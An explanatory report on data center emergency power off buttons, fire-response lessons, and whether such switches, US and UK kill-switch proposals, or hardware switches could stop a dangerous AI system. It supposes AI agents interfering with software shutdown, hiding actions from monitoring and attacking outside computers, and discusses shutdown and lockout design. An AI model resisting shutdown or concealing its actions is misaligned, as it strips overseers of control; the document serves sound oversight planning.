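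The Daejeon fire is the strongest evidence against relying on staff. Staff were on site and their manual called for cutting the power, but they didn't do it. The people responsible for keeping a data center running may be slow to shut it down, especially if they still hope to save the equipment. Firefighters can press a button without waiting for the operator to agree. In Daejeon, a button would have let them make the decision themselves, though they might still have hesitated, since they were already holding back water at the staff's request.

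None of the three fires fully tested either method. The accounts don't describe anyone pressing an EPO, and no site clearly had both the approved procedure and the qualified staff that the American exemptions require. SK C&C had a manual for fires, but the government found that it lacked a detailed plan and that staff hadn't practiced for a fire on that scale.

On this evidence, firefighters are right that they need a quick way to cut the power that doesn't depend on an outside company or a reluctant manager. But as operators argue, crews often also need someone with local knowledge, who can warn them of hazards such as lithium-ion batteries in the next room. A site with both is in the best position. If an operator omits the button, it makes sense to agree in advance that the fire commander can order the shutdown, and to keep the switches away from the rooms most likely to burn.

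BEA-RI recommends that operators hold regular exercises with the fire service, particularly at sites that keep expanding, as Strasbourg had. A useful drill would measure how long staff take to shut off each power source and confirm that the equipment is dead. The crew should also learn from it how many minutes the batteries will keep the racks live after every other source is off, which nobody knew in Strasbourg.

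## Could an EPO stop an AI system on purpose?

An emergency power off (EPO) button could stop an AI system that runs entirely inside the zone the button controls. The largest AI systems run across many zones, and often several sites, so one button would stop only part of them. Since 2025, lawmakers in the United States and Britain and a senior engineer at OpenAI have called for a dependable way to shut down an AI system that is doing serious harm or ignoring its operator. None of the proposals relies on an EPO, although the usual name for such a mechanism, "kill switch", suggests a red button on a wall.

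### The AI Kill Switch Act

The American proposal comes from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that lawmakers supported it by citing a breach of the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's models. A supporter quoted by the Office of Congressman Lieu argues that the law does not currently require the largest developers to be able to turn off a system that escapes human control.

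The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that sell access to a very large AI system and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A system is large enough if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. The Department of Homeland Security would have to require each company to be able to do four things:

- stop inference, which means stopping the trained model from producing answers
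- end users' access to the system
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk
- shut the system down

A company would normally do all four with software, and the text doesn't mention data centers, electric power or an EPO. The department would also have to consider a graduated approach, in which a company might slow the system, give it less computing power, disable one capability or move its users to an earlier version. An EPO can't do any of these because it can only turn everything off.

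After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these controls. The bill's examples of serious incidents include at least 10 deaths, $100 million in damage, and an AI system that interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down. The company would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its telemetry (records of what the system was doing). Suddenly cutting the power is a poor way to meet this duty because the most recent records, which investigators would probably want most, might still be in memory and would then be lost. Weights saved on drives would survive.

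An EPO could still be useful as a last resort. The drafters evidently expect that an AI system might resist a software shutdown, since they list that as an incident, but they don't require a second shutdown method that works without software. The department could add that requirement when it writes the detailed rules.

The bill's sponsors introduced it in the US House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026. It appears not to have become law by early December. If it hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

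### The British amendment

The British proposal applies to buildings as well as software. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, told a debate on June 2, 2026 that Britain must prepare for two types of national emergency, one involving AI and data centers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). Sobel had proposed adding "last-resort" powers to a cybersecurity bill. Eleven other MPs signed the clause, including one independent and members of Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru.

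UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would allow regulations that let a minister order the shutdown of a data center, or of an AI system that a data center runs. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had contributed to a security or operational failure that posed a catastrophic risk. Data center operators would have to prepare by:

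- installing the technical equipment they need to obey an order
- providing secure channels through which the minister can reach them
- holding regular emergency exercises
- following a review process before they restart, which includes fixing whatever went wrong

The clause leaves the choice of equipment to later regulations and doesn't name an EPO. To shut down a whole data center, the operator would need a way to stop every hall, including the equipment that runs on batteries and generators. Room EPOs could be part of that, but so could a software command, remotely operated breakers or electricians with keys.

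The clause is also limited to failures involving an AI system "used or deployed" by a data center, which it defines as a system available to many people in Britain or to providers of essential services. A model that a company is still testing privately would seem to fall outside the clause, even if the test went badly wrong.

The House of Commons finished its main work on the bill on June 16. It apparently did not adopt Sobel's clause, since Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, was seeking similar powers in the House of Lords in September. He called those powers a "vital safety net" for stopping a "runaway system" (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*).

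In UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), the government instead proposed letting a minister order providers of essential services to disable or remove a supplier's products when using them threatens national security. A minister could presumably use this power to make a hospital disconnect from a dangerous AI service, while the data center hosting the service kept running. But the order must allow a reasonable time to comply, and the minister would normally have to consult the hospital and the supplier first, which is too slow for an emergency that develops in minutes.

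In October, the minister for AI announced a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own (Narayan, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). A new government clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems (Smith, 2026, in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*).

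The bill is close to becoming law. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' changes on November 24 and that the Lords will consider the Commons' response on December 7. The magazine's summary covers the duty to report incidents and notify customers but doesn't mention a shutdown power. This suggests that Parliament hasn't accepted one, although a short summary could have left it out.

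### A switch inside the computer

In September 2025 Richard Ho, the head of hardware at OpenAI, called for kill switches in the hardware that runs AI. Ho argued that much of the work on AI safety happens in software and assumes that the hardware is secure and that someone can shut it off. Ho wanted engineers to ensure both. The recommendation was made at an industry event and has no legal status.

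An EPO is also a hardware switch, but Ho was talking about switches in the computing equipment itself. Manufacturers would have to design these into the chips, the servers or the controls of a computing cluster. (A related idea is a chip that works only while it has a valid license.) Such switches could act on one group of processors without affecting the next rack. An EPO cuts the power from outside, so it works on any computer in the zone, including old ones designed without AI safety in mind.

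### Reaching a whole site takes many presses

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the largest operating AI data center was Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, with 946 megawatts of IT power. How many EPO zones it has, if any, isn't public. If each zone covered 10 megawatts, the site would have:

946 / 10 = 94.6, or about 95 zones

Someone would therefore have to press 95 separate buttons. If it took two minutes to get from one button to the next, a single person would need a little over three hours. Ten people working at once could finish in about 18 minutes, if they all knew where to go and could get into every hall.

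Some of the buttons might also fail. The table uses the 1 percent failure rate from the earlier example of a single contact and assumes that failures are independent.

| Size of each zone | Presses needed | Chance that every zone turns off |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 MW (one Argonne power pod) | 379 | 2% |
| 10 MW | 95 | 38% |
| 15 MW (one Argonne hall) | 64 | 53% |
| 50 MW | 19 | 83% |

An operator might want small zones because they limit the damage from an accident, but they make a deliberate shutdown of the whole site slower and less reliable. Cutting the grid supply wouldn't help, because the site would switch to backup power.

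The effect of missing a zone depends on what the AI system is doing. In a large training run, thousands of processors work on the same calculation in step, so losing even a few zones usually halts the run until staff restart it from a saved copy. When a finished model is serving users, each copy works independently and may need only one or a few racks. A single 10-megawatt zone left on could power about 77 racks of 130 kilowatts each, enough to run many copies.

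Even a perfect shutdown in Memphis wouldn't stop a model that also runs elsewhere, because companies commonly send users' requests to their other sites when one goes down. This is the best argument for the American approach, which puts the duty on the company that runs the model, because that company can, at least in principle, stop the model at every site with one instruction.

A British power over data center buildings would also apply only within Britain, so a minister couldn't send someone to press an EPO button in Memphis. In the June 16 debate, published in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Sobel said that having data centers in Britain allows the government to regulate them.

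### The electrical part is the quick part

Once someone presses a working EPO, the breakers typically open in well under a second. In-rack batteries that aren't connected to the EPO may keep some servers running for another 90 seconds or more. Even that delay is short compared with the time people need to notice a problem, agree that it is serious and get an order to the right place.

Staff in a data hall can tell there is a fire from the smoke and alarms. They may notice no sign that an AI system is attacking another company's computers, because the racks are as hot and the fans as loud as during ordinary work. Someone monitoring the system's activity has to raise the alarm, and that person may be in another city.

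The legal steps add more time. Under the US bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to determine that an incident had occurred and consult two other senior officials before giving an order. A company would have up to 15 days to report an incident it had discovered. Staff on site would then have to carry out the order. In the Strasbourg fire, OVHcloud's staff took 15 minutes from the order to cut the backup supplies to one building, even though the danger was obvious.

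An EPO's speed helps only if the person who spots the problem can get the button pressed without waiting for a chain of approvals.

### Nobody has clear authority to press it

The fire codes don't authorize anyone to cut the power just because software is misbehaving. A technician who did so without instructions might lose their job. If the company decided the technician had acted maliciously, it might also call the police. That happened in California in 2007, although the administrator in that case was acting on a grudge and not to protect anybody.

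A manager at the data center may not have the authority either. AI companies rent much of their computing, so the company that understands the model often doesn't own the building, and the building's owner may not know what the model is doing. The US bill covers companies that run an AI system and sell access to it, but not a landlord who only provides space and power. An order under the bill therefore wouldn't bind the landlord's staff, who are the people close enough to press the button.

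Sobel's clause deals with this better, because it puts duties directly on data center operators and makes it a crime to ignore them. If the minister reasonably believed that an operator was breaching those duties, the regulations could allow officials to close the premises or turn off the systems themselves. Officials would still need someone to show them how, because a hall with two power feeds and its own generators is not easy to shut down.

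Staff may not cut the power even when they have written authority to do so. At Daejeon, the staff had written instructions to cut the power and didn't follow them. Staff could hesitate even longer to shut down an AI system that seems to be working normally and earns the company money.

### Working without software is its best feature

An AI agent with access to a company's systems might interfere with a software shutdown, perhaps because it is pursuing a goal its operators never intended. An outage or attack that makes a shutdown urgent might also disable the software tools for doing it. A hard-wired EPO avoids both problems because it opens the breakers without relying on software.

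This is an advantage over most of what the US bill requires, and it answers Ho's worry. But it holds only if every step between the button and the breaker is a simple electrical one. Modern power equipment often connects to a network so staff can monitor and control it remotely. To keep the EPO independent, a designer should have its signal trip the breakers directly, without passing through networked equipment.

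People also need to know when to press the button, and they get nearly all their information about an AI system through software. If the monitoring is wrong or incomplete, they may not press the button even though it works. Under the US bill, an AI system concealing its actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism counts as an incident. An independent switch needs an equally independent source of warnings, such as a separate team that keeps its own records of network traffic leaving the site.

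### Keeping the power off

After a fire, the operator and its customers want the hall running again as soon as it is safe. EPO systems therefore let the operator's own staff reset them, usually with a key and a restart sequence. In the four outages described earlier, power returned within about two hours.

Control of the reset key is a weakness when an EPO is used for a deliberate shutdown. If a government ordered the shutdown, the people with the key would work for the company that wants its system running again. They might also restart it in good faith after checking the electrical equipment and finding no fault, though that check can't show whether the AI system is safe.

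Sobel's clause would require a review and corrective measures before a data center could restart. Under the US bill, the department would use inspections or remote data to check that the company had carried out an order, but the bill sets no conditions for restarting. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and would get an answer within five days, and the shutdown would continue in the meantime. Neither proposal specifies a physical lock, so the power would stay off mainly because the company feared the penalty.

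### What a mistaken press would cost

A rough estimate shows how much the size of the shutdown matters. Suppose that each AI processor, with its share of the server and network, draws 2 kilowatts and rents for $2 an hour, though real prices vary a good deal.

| | One 10 MW zone | All 946 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 5,000 | 473,000 |
| Value of lost computing per hour | $10,000 | $946,000 |
| Value of lost computing per day | $240,000 | About $23 million |

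The estimate leaves out training progress lost since the last save, equipment that fails to restart, and harm to customers, which could easily be the largest of the three. Hospitals, banks and emergency services may depend on a model without knowing which building it runs in, and TechRepublic notes that the US bill raises concerns about business continuity. The bill would have the department weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes the rules. A court could order compensation under the British clause.

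Under the American penalties, a company that defied a shutdown order could be fined up to $20 million a day. By the same estimate, that is slightly less than the value of a day's computing at a site like Colossus 2, so the fine alone might not do much to deter a company with several such sites.

Stopping the whole site at once would also suddenly cut demand on the grid by nearly a gigawatt, about a quarter of the load that left the grid in Northern Virginia in July 2026. The operator would have to plan the shutdown with the grid company to avoid causing another emergency.

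### One system in one hall

The case for using an EPO is strongest when a company is testing a new AI system in a single hall. Suppose the system has 10 megawatts of computing to itself, has no copies running elsewhere and begins to attack computers outside the company. The software controls don't respond, so a technician presses the EPO button by the door. The attack stops within seconds or, at worst, a few minutes later when the last in-rack battery runs down, and no other customer loses service.

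In that situation it would make sense to press the button even on fairly weak evidence. If the attack would do $100 million in damage, the threshold in the US bill, and the press would prevent all of it, then losing a day's computing in one zone is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real attack is more than:

$240,000 / $100 million = 0.24 percent

For the whole 946-megawatt site, the same calculation gives 23 percent. Managers would want to be much surer before shutting down everything, and becoming surer takes time. If the system also ran at other sites, pressing the button might prevent very little of the damage, and under the same calculation it would be better to wait for the company to stop the model everywhere.

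The hall may not have an EPO button, though, because an operator can lawfully leave it out. New AI halls with overhead cables have little reason to accept the wiring rules that would require one. A government that based its emergency plan on EPOs would first have to find out which sites had them. It would then be relying on equipment meant for fires, which is wired to stop the cooling along with the servers, and the operator would control the reset.

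An EPO is therefore a sensible backup for a contained test, and companies that run risky tests could reasonably choose a data hall that has one, but it is a poor basis for a government power to shut down AI systems nationwide.

### Building a deliberate shutdown on the same breakers

An operator could use much of the same equipment to stop a whole site reliably. It could add a site-wide control that signals every zone, or extend the written power-removal procedure that some sites without buttons must already keep. The table compares the two options for the 95-zone site.

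| Need | Site-wide control with a lockout | Extended written procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Every zone connected to it | Every zone that staff can enter |
| Speed once someone gives the order | About a minute and a half, with zones tripping one second apart | 18 minutes or more with ten people |
| Authority | People chosen in advance hold the keys | A named person gives the order and others carry it out |
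| Independence from software | Good, if the circuit is hard-wired | Good, if the order can arrive by a separate channel |
| Staying off | Locks on the control and the breakers | Locks on the breakers |
| A mistake | Could stop the whole site | Staff can stop partway through |

A site-wide control would be a new circuit, separate from the fire EPOs, which would have to keep working as before. It could leave the fans and pumps on so the servers cool down safely, since there would be no smoke to spread. Cutting power to the zones one at a time would disturb the grid less than cutting power to them all at once.

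The obvious danger is a false signal. In the earlier example, each button had a 0.5 percent chance of a false press in a year. With one button for each of the 95 zones, the site could expect a false press about every two years, and each would stop 10 megawatts. A site-wide control with the same false-trip rate would operate by mistake once in 200 years on average, but it would stop all 946 megawatts. Averaged over time, the lost capacity is almost the same, so adding a site-wide control to the zone buttons would roughly double the loss.

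Requiring two people in different places to turn keys would make a mistake much less likely, but the shutdown would be slower and more likely to fail when needed. A broken wire also matters more here, because if the circuit were designed to trip when it lost voltage, a digger that cut one cable could shut down the site. Most designers would probably choose a circuit that needs voltage to trip, and monitor it constantly for faults.

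Distance is another difficulty. The wires in a room EPO are short, but a campus may be a kilometer or more across. Dedicated cables, with a simple relay panel in each building, would preserve the independence from software that makes an EPO attractive. Sending the signal over the site's computer network, which already reaches every building, would be cheaper but would lose that independence.

For the lockout, operators can use the same method as electricians, who open a circuit's breaker before working on it and padlock the breaker so that nobody can close it. Several people can add their own locks to the same breaker, and it stays open until the last lock is removed. After a deliberate shutdown, the operator and a government inspector could each add a lock, so that neither could restore the power alone. If the 946-megawatt site were made of 2.5-megawatt pods, it would have about 379 pods,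 each with at least one breaker to lock. The work would not be difficult, but it would take a small team a day.

**A written procedure.** Sites that use the exemption in section 645.10(B) of the electrical code, or the alternative in NFPA 75, already have approved instructions for removing power and qualified people available at all hours. These are two of the hardest things to arrange from nothing. The instructions cover a room or zone in a fire, so an operator would need to add several things before using them to stop an AI system:

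- the order in which staff should shut down the halls
- who can give the instruction, and how staff can check that it is genuine
- which records to save first, and how long staff may spend saving them
- which equipment must stay on, such as cooling, lighting and fire protection
- who must agree before anyone restores the power

The authority having jurisdiction (AHJ) could confirm that the new steps don't interfere with fire safety. But a building department has no particular knowledge of AI, so some other body would have to approve the rest. The procedure is also slower than a switch and depends on staff who are willing to act, but it lets them save the telemetry that the US bill would have companies preserve. If the order is found to be a mistake after ten minutes, half the site may still be running.

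**Drills.** Sobel's clause would require regular exercises, and either method needs them. Staff could test one zone at a time when it is already out of service for maintenance, since nobody would agree to turn off 946 megawatts for practice. Testing all 95 zones would take almost eight years at one a month, or just under a year at two a week. The operator could practice the rest of the procedure without operating a breaker, by sending an unannounced test order and timing how long it takes to reach someone who is able and allowed to carry it out.

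The inspectors would also need to check, without relying on the operator's software, whether a shutdown had worked. They could start with the utility's meter, where the reading for a site that had been drawing close to a gigawatt should fall to a small fraction of that. The meter can't detect servers running on batteries or on-site generators, so someone would still have to walk through the halls and test the racks for voltage.
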